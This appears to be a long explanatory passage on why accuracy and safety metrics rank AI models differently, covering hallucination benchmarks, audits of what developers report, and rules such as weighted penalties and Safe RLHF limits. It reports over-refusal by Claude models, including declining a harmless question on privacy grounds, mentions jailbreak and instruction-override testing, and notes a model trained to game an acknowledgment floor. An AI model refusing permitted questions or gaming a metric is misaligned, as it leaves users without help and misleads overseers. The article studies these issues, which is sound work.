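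No model has led on both accuracy and hallucination rate in any of the 2026 rankings described here. In April, according to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, with 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, with 17%. In October, the company released version 1.1 of the test, which dropped the questions that had become too easy. As of December 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate, with 79%, and Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, as having the lowest hallucination rate, with 4%.

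Fable 5.2 also has the highest index, 67, so it must answer about 12% of the questions incorrectly, which gives it a hallucination rate of about 57%, roughly fourteen times Carbon's. Carbon can be wrong on at most about 4% of all questions. Its index is no higher than 64, the third-best score, so its accuracy can be at most about 66%. Fable 5.2 is therefore more accurate than Carbon but also makes more errors, whether errors are measured by hallucination rate or as a share of all questions.

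The index puts Fable 5.2 first because it subtracts one point for a wrong answer. A large enough penalty would put Carbon first. If Carbon's accuracy were 60%, for example, it would overtake Fable 5.2 once the penalty exceeded about 1.8 points. By the formula in the theory section, that penalty suits a user who wants an answer only when it has at least a 65% chance of being right.

Successive models from one developer make a better comparison, although they still differ in more than training. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but its hallucination rate was 50% instead of 88%. Most of the improvement must have come from replacing wrong answers with abstentions or partial answers. The next large model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a rate of 4% on the revised questions. It scored 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence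 Index, and the company's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the gains to fewer hallucinations and stronger performance as an agent. The index includes AA-Omniscience, so fewer wrong answers on that test raise the overall score directly.

Carbon followed a month later. It scored nine points higher than Argon overall but hallucinated more, at a rate of 11% compared with Argon's 4%, according to 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon also had the best AA-Omniscience score at its launch. If both reports refer to the same version of the test, Carbon must have answered more questions correctly than Argon to outweigh its extra errors.

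The 11% is probably for Carbon's high reasoning setting, which Artificial Analysis used for its launch results, while the 4% in the December ranking is for the medium setting. If so, changing the amount of reasoning changes the hallucination rate without retraining.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models on two tests of factual knowledge, without web search. The tests were SimpleQA and a set of questions about real people, such as their birth dates and spouses, in which the whole response counts as a hallucination if any detail is wrong.

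The Claude models made very few false statements about people, but their refusal rate reached 70% across the hallucination tests. On the test about people, they refused almost ten times as often as OpenAI's o3, which gave more than twice as many fully correct responses but also hallucinated more. The ranking therefore depends on whether one counts correct answers, which favors o3, or false statements, which favors Claude. GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning, did best on this test, so a better balance was possible than either company's reasoning models achieved.

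On SimpleQA, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers, although o3 answered many more questions. If each model is right on half the questions it answers, o3 scores higher when a wrong answer loses fewer points than a correct one gains, and the Claude models score higher when a wrong answer loses more.

The equal ratios also suggest a weakness in how the Claude models abstained. A model that declines the questions it is least likely to get right should be right more often on the rest. The Claude models were no more reliable than o3 on the questions they answered, so they either knew less than o3 or often declined the wrong questions. OpenAI found examples of the second problem. Sonnet 4 refused on privacy grounds to name the building where a well-known YouTuber got married, while Opus 4 answered correctly. On a question about an Indian politician,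 Opus 4 said it did not have the information, while Sonnet 4 gave the correct month and year.

OpenAI warns against treating the results as an exact comparison. SimpleQA consists of questions chosen to be hard for ChatGPT, which puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. OpenAI also suggests that the models struggled because they had been trained to expect web search. They answer nearly all of these questions correctly when search is available.

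The safety tests in the exercise also disagreed with each other. The Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Mistakes by the automatic grader caused part of the jailbreak gap, and after OpenAI accounted for them, the Claude models did about as well as o3 in one of the tests.

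## Audits of what papers and model releases report

Readers can tell that two metrics rank training methods in opposite orders only if someone has measured both on the same models and published the results. Several research groups have checked which metrics papers and model releases report. They found capability metrics far more often than safety-relevant ones, but such counts do not show why metrics are missing.

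### What a missing metric can mean

When a company reports a new model's accuracy but not its calibration error, it may never have measured calibration, or it may have measured it and not published the result. It may also have published the result elsewhere, such as in a system card, a long document about a model's tests and risks.

The reason affects any estimate of how common opposite rankings are. Let *π* be the true share of comparisons in which the two metrics conflict. Let *r*<sub>c</sub> be the chance that researchers publish the second metric when it conflicts with the first, and *r*<sub>a</sub> the chance when the two agree. Readers then see conflicts in this share of the published comparisons:

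$$\text{published share} = \frac{\pi\, r_c}{\pi\, r_c + (1-\pi)\, r_a}$$

For example, suppose the metrics conflict in 40 of 100 comparisons, and researchers publish the second metric in 30% of those cases but in 90% of the other 60. Readers see 12 conflicts and 54 agreements, so conflicts seem to occur 18% of the time instead of 40%. If researchers omit the metric for reasons unrelated to the result, the published share stays at 40%. Published results can also overstate how often the metrics conflict, because a researcher who finds a striking conflict has a good reason to publish it.

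The missing metric is sometimes the capability one, as in Han and colleagues' comparison of training stages and Stanford HAI's list of hallucination rates.

Medical researchers can detect outcome switching, in which outcomes are dropped, added or changed in importance, by comparing a clinical trial's published article with its protocol. Investigators write the protocol before the trial begins and list the outcomes they will measure. In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) compared protocols and articles for 102 trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in the 1990s. In 62% of the trials, the articles had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. On average, the articles reported 50% of a trial's efficacy outcomes and 65% of its harm outcomes incompletely. Statistically significant results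 were more likely to be reported in full.

AI developers rarely publish a list of planned tests before they train a model, so auditors usually have no such list to compare with a release. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) doubt that the benchmarks companies highlight reflect all their internal tests. But their audit, like the others described here, counts only what is absent from the published material.

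### Research papers

Researchers most often report a model's performance on a benchmark with a single metric, according to *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020). In *Square One Bias in NLP*, Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022) classified all 461 papers presented as talks at ACL 2021, a leading conference on language processing, and found that 38.8% evaluated their models only by accuracy or F1. F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

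The other 61% did not necessarily report a safety-relevant metric, because many areas of language processing have their own capability scores. For instance, only 15.5% of papers in the track on translation and multilingual systems relied on accuracy or F1 alone, but just 5.2% made a contribution on fairness.

Ruder and colleagues also recorded whether each paper contributed something on four further dimensions.

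| Dimension | Share of the 461 papers |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 17.8% |
| Multiple languages | 13.9% |
| Interpretability | 11.7% |
| Fairness and bias | 6.3% |
| None of the four | 56.6% |
| More than one of the four | 6.1% |

Most papers in the last row combined efficiency with another dimension. Fewer than 1% of the papers combined two or more of the other three dimensions. Likewise, only one of ten papers the researchers checked from an interpretability workshop also dealt with another dimension. Researchers who study one property therefore rarely find out how their method affects the others.

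These figures are only a rough guide to how often papers omit safety-relevant metrics. The four dimensions do not include calibration, honesty or robustness. A paper also had to make a real contribution on a dimension to count, so one that reported an extra score in an appendix might not have counted. The conference took place before the release of ChatGPT, and language models and the ways of testing them have changed a great deal since then.

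Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, audited the image classification papers from MICCAI 2023, a selective medical imaging conference. They found that 72.4% of the papers reported accuracy and 3.3%, or about four papers, reported expected calibration error. Some others may have measured calibration in another way, such as with a plot, but none of the other metrics listed in the audit measures calibration.

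More than 80% of the papers claimed that their new method was better than earlier ones, but only 13% of the classification papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The typical gap in accuracy between the two best methods was one percentage point, and the typical test set had 500 images.

Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the second-placed method is actually at least as good as the winner. That probability depends on how many images each method alone gets right. Suppose the methods score 81% and 80% on 500 images, and both are right on 67% of them, the median overlap the researchers measured in other imaging tasks. The winner alone is then right on 70 images and the runner-up alone on 65. This five-image lead has a standard error of about √135, or 11.6 images, so there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the winner is not truly better.

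Among the 43 classification papers with enough data for this calculation, the chance that the accuracy lead was luck was above 5% in 86% of papers and above 30% in 58%. The researchers had to assume the overlap because papers rarely report it, but other plausible values led to the same conclusion. Many of these papers named a winner based on an accuracy lead that could easily have been luck, and did not report the metric that might have favored another method.

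Failing to report calibration is most serious when doctors or patients will act on the probability a model gives. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 cancer studies published between January and September 2019. Discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients who will have an outcome above those who will not, was reported in 76% of the studies. Only 18% reported calibration, and only seven studies adequately reported both.

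Good discrimination does not make up for poor calibration. If three patients have true risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, and a model predicts 20%, 40% and 80%, it ranks them perfectly but doubles every risk, which might persuade some to accept a harsh treatment they do not need. Thirty-six of the 62 studies set out to predict individual risks, but only 11 of the 62 reported calibration, so at least 25 of those 36 did not show whether their predicted risks were accurate.

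Other researchers often cannot fill the gap themselves, because only ten of the 62 studies gave enough information to apply the model to a new patient. A companion review of the same studies, *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2022), found that fewer than half of their 152 models were fully reported or otherwise available.

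### Model releases

Stanford HAI checked which benchmarks the developers of seven leading models had reported, out of nine for capability and nine for "responsible AI". The responsible AI benchmarks cover bias, harmful requests, dangerous knowledge, manipulation and factual accuracy. The counts below come from Stanford HAI's two tables.

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported, of 9 | Responsible AI benchmarks reported, of 9 |
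|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers reported 36 of a possible 63 capability results (57%) but only 5 of 63 responsible AI results (8%). The difference partly reflects which benchmarks Stanford HAI chose. A company that tests for harmful answers with its own private questions has no result recorded for that property, even though it has measured it. None of the nine responsible AI benchmarks tests the faithfulness of written reasoning, and only SimpleQA, the factual test described earlier, is relevant to whether a model abstains when it does not know.

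Outside testing organizations only partly make up for this. Stanford HAI notes that the best-known ones, such as Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, concentrate on reasoning, programming, mathematics and multimodal tasks. It says one reason developers have not settled on common tests for some properties is that a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. That reason applies less to jailbreak resistance and refusals, which are easier to compare across uses.

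#### What companies choose to highlight

Baack and colleagues collected every benchmark that 11 developers named in their announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. The announcements for 112 of these releases highlighted at least one benchmark, and there were 231 different benchmarks in total.

Baack and colleagues write that none of the 231 benchmarks addresses bias, harm or safety. That is slightly too strong, because they describe their health category, which contains two benchmarks, as covering both accuracy and safety. Another 11 benchmarks (about 5%) test factual knowledge and the avoidance of hallucinations, while about 51 test mathematics. None of their 22 categories is for calibration, honesty, faithfulness or robustness.

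Even the 5% figure overstates how much the announcements reveal about false statements. SimpleQA, the most popular factual benchmark, ranked eighth overall. A company can choose to report only the share of SimpleQA questions its model answered correctly, and that measure rewards guessing, as OpenAI's comparison of two of its own models showed.

The announcements also make it hard to compare models on capability. Most of the benchmarks (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most popular, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of announcements. Companies also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that named it described it that way, while others called it a test of reasoning or of agents. Developers tested their own models on 36 benchmarks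 that they had wholly or partly created.

Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks largely to tell a story of progress. Their evidence fits that view, but they did not observe how companies chose which benchmarks to report. A company might also cite a new benchmark because its models had nearly reached the maximum score on the old ones.

#### How much detail companies give

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, covered more models and a wider range of documents, including technical reports, system cards and blog posts. They scored 186 company reports on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content (such as toxic text), unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost and the working conditions of data workers. A report got 0 for a subject it did not mention, 1 for a vague remark such as "We check for X", 2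 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to understand it.

Company reports averaged 0.72 and outside evaluations 2.62, but the two averages are not directly comparable. Company reports got a zero for each subject they left out, so a report that covered only two of the seven subjects, both in full detail, would average 0.86. The researchers found the outside evaluations by searching for each subject, and these could not have averaged 2.62 if a study of bias, for example, also got zeros for the other six subjects. The comparison therefore shows that outside evaluators give more detail on the subjects they choose, while companies leave most subjects out.

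The trend over time avoids this problem because it compares company reports with one another. The next table averages the published quarterly scores by year, weighting each quarter by its number of models. The scores cover only what companies published at release, and their overall average is 0.55.

| Year of release | Models | All seven subjects | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
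| 2022 | 17 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.59 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies, so new companies that report little could explain only part of the fall. Meta's score for bias fell from 3 for Llama 2 in 2023 to 1 for Llama 4 in 2025, although its score for environmental cost was 3 for both. The overall decline was not steady. The average for all companies rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, but the third-quarter figure covers only 11 models.

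The researchers also interviewed people who build or evaluate models, and their answers suggest that results can be missing for several reasons. Some described tests that companies never run. One said that companies often evaluate social impacts only if doing so helps sell the product or affects business metrics, or if regulation requires it. Others said that most of these subjects have no good tests, and that designing them takes a long time.

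Two interviewees described something closer to deliberate omission. One called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. The other said companies report nothing about the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". The interviewees said sensitive content got more attention because it is easier to measure and because companies understand how it can damage their reputation.

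The interviews were few and anonymous, so they cannot show how common each reason is. The study also did not cover calibration, honesty or faithfulness. If the same incentives apply to those properties, companies will report them mainly when customers ask for them or when a bad result would become public anyway.

Audits can also differ on which companies are the most open. OpenAI's average in the study by Reuel and colleagues was 0.74 and Anthropic's was 0.51, but in the Stanford HAI tables Anthropic's model had three responsible AI results and OpenAI's had one. The two audits covered different models and subjects, so a low score in either one does not establish that a company publishes little about safety.

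The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader measure of what companies disclose about their models, also fell. Stanford HAI reports that its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then dropped to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition changed some of the questions and added companies, so the drop does not come entirely from companies becoming more secretive.

### Internal tests and system cards

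Companies can fairly object that these audits miss much of their safety work. Stanford HAI acknowledges that the leading developers run internal evaluations, try to break their own models and test for alignment. Baack and colleagues deliberately left out model cards and other technical documents, where companies usually put safety results. Their finding that almost no announcement mentions safety therefore applies only to advertising, and many of the missing results may be in a document published the same day.

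The objection applies less to Reuel and colleagues, who searched those documents and still found little on most of the topics they studied. But they excluded reports by outside safety testers, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute, from their scores because those reports mostly concern other risks, such as biological weapons. A company could have published a great deal about those risks without raising its average score.

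Even a thorough system card may not help a reader compare models. If one company reports how often its model lies on a private test and a second company uses a different test, readers can't tell which model is more honest because the two numbers are on different scales. Capability results are easier to compare because several companies report the same few benchmarks.

To compare training methods, readers also need results from before and after a training step, or from two versions of a model that differ only in their training. A system card that covers only the finished model does not provide these. OpenAI's GPT-4 report was unusual in showing calibration before and after post-training. Developers can also release checkpoints from each training stage, as OLMo 3's developers did, so that outsiders can run the tests themselves.

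### Reporting standards

Tu and colleagues found that reasoning models attempted far more questions than instruction-tuned ones. They also proposed a minimum standard for studies of RLVR. Under this standard, researchers should compare models at equal computing budgets, show how much the results vary, track calibration and abstention as well as accuracy, and check whether the test questions leaked into the training data. If a language model judges the answers, they should also test how much the results depend on that judge.

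Requiring researchers to track calibration and abstention would reveal many cases where metrics rank training methods in opposite orders, but only if researchers choose the measures carefully. In the HotpotQA experiment by Damani and colleagues, ordinary RLVR improved both accuracy and expected calibration error, but the model's confidence was useless for spotting its mistakes, as measured by AUROC.

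The audits of papers described above cover work published between 2019 and 2023, so they cannot show whether researchers follow this standard, which dates from 2025. Some later studies meet parts of it. Ma and colleagues reported several measures of calibration alongside accuracy, and He and colleagues reported how often their models abstained. But these researchers were studying confidence and abstention, so they had to measure them, and their papers are weak evidence of what other researchers do.

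Repeating the training is probably the hardest habit to establish, because every extra run takes as much compute as the first. In the studies described earlier, Zhao and colleagues repeated their training with different random seeds, but Latif and colleagues trained only once with each method.

Medicine has a longer record of how well voluntary reporting standards work. In 2015, researchers published TRIPOD, a 22-item checklist of what studies of clinical prediction models should report, including how well the model performs. Four years later, the cancer studies reviewed by Dhiman and colleagues followed a median of 41% of the applicable items, and the best followed 67%. An earlier review had found that reporting improved after TRIPOD but that problems remained.

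The TRIPOD group wrote the checklist mainly for regression models, so some authors may have thought it did not apply to them. The group has since published a version for machine learning. Dhiman and colleagues also want journals to endorse such guidelines and allow more space for details. A journal or conference can go further and require a complete checklist for publication, but a company can publish a blog post without one.

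The people interviewed by Reuel and colleagues suggested shared templates, automated tools and legislation for companies. One warned that companies could end up writing their own rules unless governments take technical advice from outside experts. The researchers add that legal protection for companies that disclose problems could make them less afraid to publish bad results. This protection might help with results that companies have withheld, but it would do little for properties that nobody has measured.

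An easier reform would be to ask developers to explain why a release has no score for a standard metric. They could write "not measured", link to the result, or state that they have chosen not to publish it. A developer could give a false reason, but an auditor with access to its internal records could check it, much as Chan and colleagues checked articles against trial protocols.

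## Rules for choosing between methods when the metrics disagree

When neither of two methods wins on every metric, a developer needs a rule for weighing one property against another, and the choice of rule can change which method wins. The SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini is a useful test case for these rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the same scores for the two models as the company's later article on hallucination, and adds scores for five other models. None of the seven could search the web.

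| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |

For the five extra models, the last column is what remains after the other two. These models are finished products that differ in more than their training, but the rules apply the same way to any set of scores.

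### Checks before any rule applies

Two metrics disagree only if method A is really ahead on one and method B on the other, so both gaps have to be larger than chance would explain. When both models answer the same questions, the useful evidence comes from the questions that only one of them gets right. If *b* questions are right only for A and *c* only for B, then

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

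and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be luck. Suppose that o4-mini gets 240 of 1,000 questions right, gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 220, and 160 of these are the same questions. Then *b* is 80, *c* is 60 and *z* is 1.7, which is not quite convincing. With four times as many questions in the same proportions, *z* would be 3.4. The gap in wrong answers is not in doubt, since a difference of 490 in 1,000 gives a *z* of at least 15 however the answers overlap.

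The accuracy lead has other weaknesses. OpenAI rounded the scores, so the true gap could be anywhere from one to three points. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* also estimates that about 3% of the test's questions have flaws such as ambiguity, which is more than the reported two-point gap between the models.

A paired test accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but it doesn't account for variation between training runs. Suppose three runs of method A reach 78%, 80% and 82% accuracy, and three runs of method B reach 75%, 77% and 79%. The averages differ by three points, with a standard error of about 1.6. With so few runs, a gap needs to be nearly 2.8 standard errors to be convincing, and this one is only 1.8. Outsiders cannot retrain OpenAI's models to measure this variation, so the SimpleQA scores are evidence only about the two models themselves.

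Each method should also get the same number of tuning attempts and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint, since the choice of checkpoint alone doubled the number of opposite rankings in the comparison by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. The SimpleQA table shows o4-mini at a single setting, at which it almost never declines, and a different instruction might make it decline more. To match the newer model, it would have to drop 49 of its 75 wrong answers per 100 questions while losing no more than 2 of its 24 right ones. If it declined at random until it was wrong on only 26% of questions, it would be right on 8%.

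The remaining step is to check that the safety metric measures what its name suggests. In the same comparison, Llama Guard labeled many incoherent replies unsafe, so its safety score partly reflected lost ability. On SimpleQA, a model can lower its error rate by declining to answer more questions, and a wrong answer may be an honest mistake, so the error rate doesn't measure honesty.

A second test of the same property can show whether a result holds up. When OpenAI asked for longer factual answers, the GPT-5 reasoning models made significantly fewer errors than their predecessors, as they had on SimpleQA. The size of the improvement was less consistent. On the longer answers, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, while on SimpleQA its error rate was only six percentage points lower.

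### Discarding dominated methods

The least controversial rule is to discard any method that another one dominates. This rule does not decide between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, since each wins on one metric. But four of the seven models beat o4-mini on both metrics. The rule leaves only gpt-5-thinking, which has the most right answers, and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which has the fewest wrong ones.

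The rule assumes that the list of metrics is complete. A developer who needs a small, cheap model would add price as a third metric, and o4-mini would return to the frontier if it cost less than the four models that beat it. With more metrics, the rule can discard fewer methods. If the metrics were unrelated, one method would dominate the other in half of all pairs when there are two metrics, but in only one pair in 32 when there are six. Noise can also keep a bad method on the frontier, since a lead of a tenth of a point on one metric is enough to prevent another method from dominating it.

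### Weights and exchange rates

To decide between the survivors, a developer can subtract a penalty *L* for each wrong answer:

$$\text{score} = \text{right} - L \times \text{wrong}$$

The two small models tie when 24 − 75*L* equals 22 − 26*L*, so the break-even penalty is 2/49, or about 0.041 points per error. Allowing for rounding, it is between 0.02 and 0.06. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about 1/25 as much harm as a right answer does good is better off with gpt-5-thinking-mini. By the threshold formula from the theory section, the break-even penalty suits someone who wants an answer whenever it has at least a 4% chance of being right. The raw counts also give 4%, since o4-mini attempted 51 more questions per hundred and got two more right.

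An equivalent rule gives accuracy a weight of *w* and the share of questions without a wrong answer a weight of 1 − *w*. Under this rule, o4-mini wins only if *w* is above 49/51, or about 96%. OpenAI recommends penalizing confident errors more than uncertainty, and here almost any such penalty is enough to make o4-mini lose.

Weights are harder to choose when the metrics have different units, such as accuracy and memory use. A common solution is to rescale each metric so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, but then how much a lead on one metric counts relative to a lead on another depends on which other models are in the table. With only the two small models, a two-point lead in accuracy counts as much as a 49-point lead in errors, so equal weights give a tie. With all seven models, the accuracy lead shrinks to 0.05 on the new scale while the error lead stays at 1.

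Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, tried to estimate exchange rates from the models themselves. Dynaboard was a public platform that tested language models on accuracy, speed, memory, fairness and robustness. It ordered the models by performance, looked at each neighboring pair, and calculated how much a metric *M* changed for each point of performance. The average over the *n* − 1 pairs is the exchange rate:

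$$\mathrm{AMRS}(M) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\left|\frac{M(x_i)-M(x_{i+1})}{\mathrm{perf}(x_i)-\mathrm{perf}(x_{i+1})}\right|$$

Dividing a metric by its exchange rate converts it into points of performance. The Dynascore is the weighted sum of the converted scores:

$$\mathrm{Dynascore}(x) = \sum_M w_M\,\frac{M(x)}{\mathrm{AMRS}(M)}$$

By default, performance gets half the weight and the other metrics share the rest, but users can change these weights. Equal weights would have favored useless models that need almost no memory.

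On SimpleQA, the second metric can be the share of questions without a wrong answer, which is 25% for o4-mini and 74% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. With only these two models, the exchange rate is 49/2, or 24.5, and both get a Dynascore of 12.5. The formula derives the exchange rate by treating both models as equally useful, so by default it always gives a tie when each of two methods wins on one metric. With all seven models, the exchange rate falls to 5.8, and gpt-5-thinking-mini leads by 17.4 to 14.2. This rate is an average, and about 70% of it still comes from the original pair because the formula divides by their accuracy gap of only two points.

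The method also treats what developers have built as a guide to what users want. If developers have neglected a safety property, the exchange rate will reflect that neglect. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues call the default rates a starting point and warn that a Dynascore is meaningful only relative to the other models on the same leaderboard.

Their results also show that safety metrics can mislead. On a sentiment test, a program that always gave the same answer scored 100% for fairness and robustness because changing the input never changed its output. It ranked above FastText, an older text classifier that did much better at the task itself (53.3 compared with 35.9).

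A less obvious fault of weighted sums is that they can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose method A scores 90 on accuracy and 50 on safety, B scores 50 and 90, and C scores 69 on both. Neither A nor B beats C on both metrics, and a developer who wanted at least 60 on each would choose C. But A or B has a higher weighted sum than C under every choice of weights.

A single weighted total hides a value judgment, as critics object, but so does ranking by accuracy alone, which gives every other metric a weight of zero. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, argue that leaderboards reward qualities that can differ from what is useful to the people who work with the models. Publishing the break-even penalty makes the judgment visible. Readers don't have to agree on an exact weight for errors if they can tell whether theirs is above or below 0.041.

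### Expected cost in a stated use

Weights are easier to defend when they come from the consequences of using a model. Let *v* be the value of a right answer, *e* the cost of a wrong one, and *a* the cost of getting no answer. The value of a model per 100 questions is then

$$V = v \times \text{right} - e \times \text{wrong} - a \times \text{not attempted}$$

On the SimpleQA figures, o4-mini is the better choice only when 2*v* + 51*a* is greater than 49*e*, where *v* is the value of a right answer, *a* is the penalty for declining and *e* is the penalty for an error. If declining has no penalty, the break-even value of *e*/*v* is 0.041, as before. If the penalty for declining is half the value of a right answer, the break-even rises to 0.56. If declining is as bad as an error, o4-mini always wins, and ranking by accuracy is correct.

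Unlike the earlier rules, this one can also show that neither model is worth using. Suppose a right answer saves an office worker five minutes, a refusal wastes one minute, and a wrong answer wastes two because it is easy to spot. Over 100 questions, the worker loses 31 minutes with o4-mini and saves 6 with gpt-5-thinking-mini. If each wrong answer instead wastes an hour, the worker loses about 73 hours with o4-mini and 25 with gpt-5-thinking-mini, so neither is worth using.

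If declining carries no penalty and price does not matter, gpt-5-thinking is worth using, and is the best of the seven models, as long as a wrong answer does less than 1.375 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Above that ratio, every model does more harm than good. So although gpt-5-thinking-mini is on the Pareto frontier, it is never the best choice unless its lower running cost is taken into account.

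The rule requires error rates from the intended use, which SimpleQA cannot supply because OpenAI chose its questions to be difficult. It also requires an estimate of the harm each kind of error causes. An office can estimate the time lost to a wrong date, but nobody has a reliable figure for the harm from helping someone make a weapon, and a small error in that figure could outweigh everything else in the sum.

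### Setting a floor

When a cost is too uncertain or too serious to trade, a developer can set a minimum standard for safety and choose the most capable method that meets it. With a ceiling on wrong answers, which is the same thing as a floor on the share without one, the rule for SimpleQA is

$$\max\ \text{right} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{wrong} \le d$$

If the ceiling *d* is 75% or more, o4-mini wins. If it is between 26% and 75%, gpt-5-thinking-mini wins, and below 26% neither is acceptable. A developer who sets the ceiling after seeing the scores can therefore choose the winner by setting it at 80% or 70%. The ceiling should come from outside the comparison, and the developer should write it down before seeing the scores.

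*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used a limit of this kind during training. Paid raters compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labeled each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. The raters agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave one overall preference, perhaps because they each weighed the two properties differently.

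From these judgments, the researchers trained a reward model *R* for helpfulness and a cost model *C* for harm, which gives positive scores to harmful answers and negative scores to safe ones. Training then maximizes average reward while keeping average cost at or below a limit *d*. (They wrote the limit with the opposite sign. The form here follows *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025).) A Lagrange multiplier *λ* turns the limit into a penalty:

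$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[C] - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier *λ* is a weight that adjusts during training. It rises while the model is too harmful, which puts more emphasis on safety, and falls once the model meets the limit, which makes helpfulness count for more. In the SimpleQA case, suppose the ceiling on errors is 50% and a developer starts with o4-mini. Its error rate is 25 points too high, so *λ* rises. Once *λ* passes 0.041, which is also the break-even penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini has the higher score.

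Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an early open model. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts, which included deliberate attacks, fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human judges also found the final model much more helpful than the original, so in this experiment a limit on harm did not prevent gains in helpfulness.

The adjustable multiplier did better than all seven fixed penalties it was compared with, which ranged from 0.01 to 100. This is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, because if training with the multiplier settles at some value of *λ*, a fixed penalty of that size has the same best solution in theory. The advantage may come from changing the penalty during training, or from finding a good value between the seven tested. GPT-4 judged this comparison, too.

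A limit on an average can conceal serious failures. Dai and colleagues first wrote their goal as a limit on every response, then replaced it with an average because the stricter version was hard to train. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the resulting problem "safety compensation". In their example, a model gives one very safe answer with a cost of −10 and one unsafe answer with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero. Their solution is to count only the harmful part of each cost:

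$$\{C\}^+ = \max(C,\,0)$$

The safe answer now counts as 0 and the unsafe one as 5, so the average is 2.5 and the model fails. Peng and colleagues also tested the new penalty on a model that already met the average limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make the model safer, while training with the new penalty reduced the number of unsafe responses.

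The SimpleQA error rate cannot hide errors in quite this way, because right answers do not cancel wrong ones. But an overall rate of 26% could still mean 10% errors on four-fifths of the subjects and 90% on the rest, so a developer may need to set separate maximum error rates for the subjects that matter most.

Sampling error can hide a violation when a model's measured error rate is just under the limit. A model that measures 26% on 1,000 questions could have a true error rate of about 28%. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor to Safe RLHF that requires the limit to hold with high confidence, not just on average. A developer comparing finished models can do the same by checking that the upper end of the margin of error is within the limit.

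The main objection to floors is that they encourage developers to train models specifically to pass them. Sivakumaran and colleagues saw this effect in a second model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, when they rewarded it for acknowledging hints. Its average acknowledgment rate rose from 56.7% to 65.6%, while its accuracy fell from 51.5% to about 47%. A 62% floor on acknowledgment rate would have selected this version over the original and every other version they trained.

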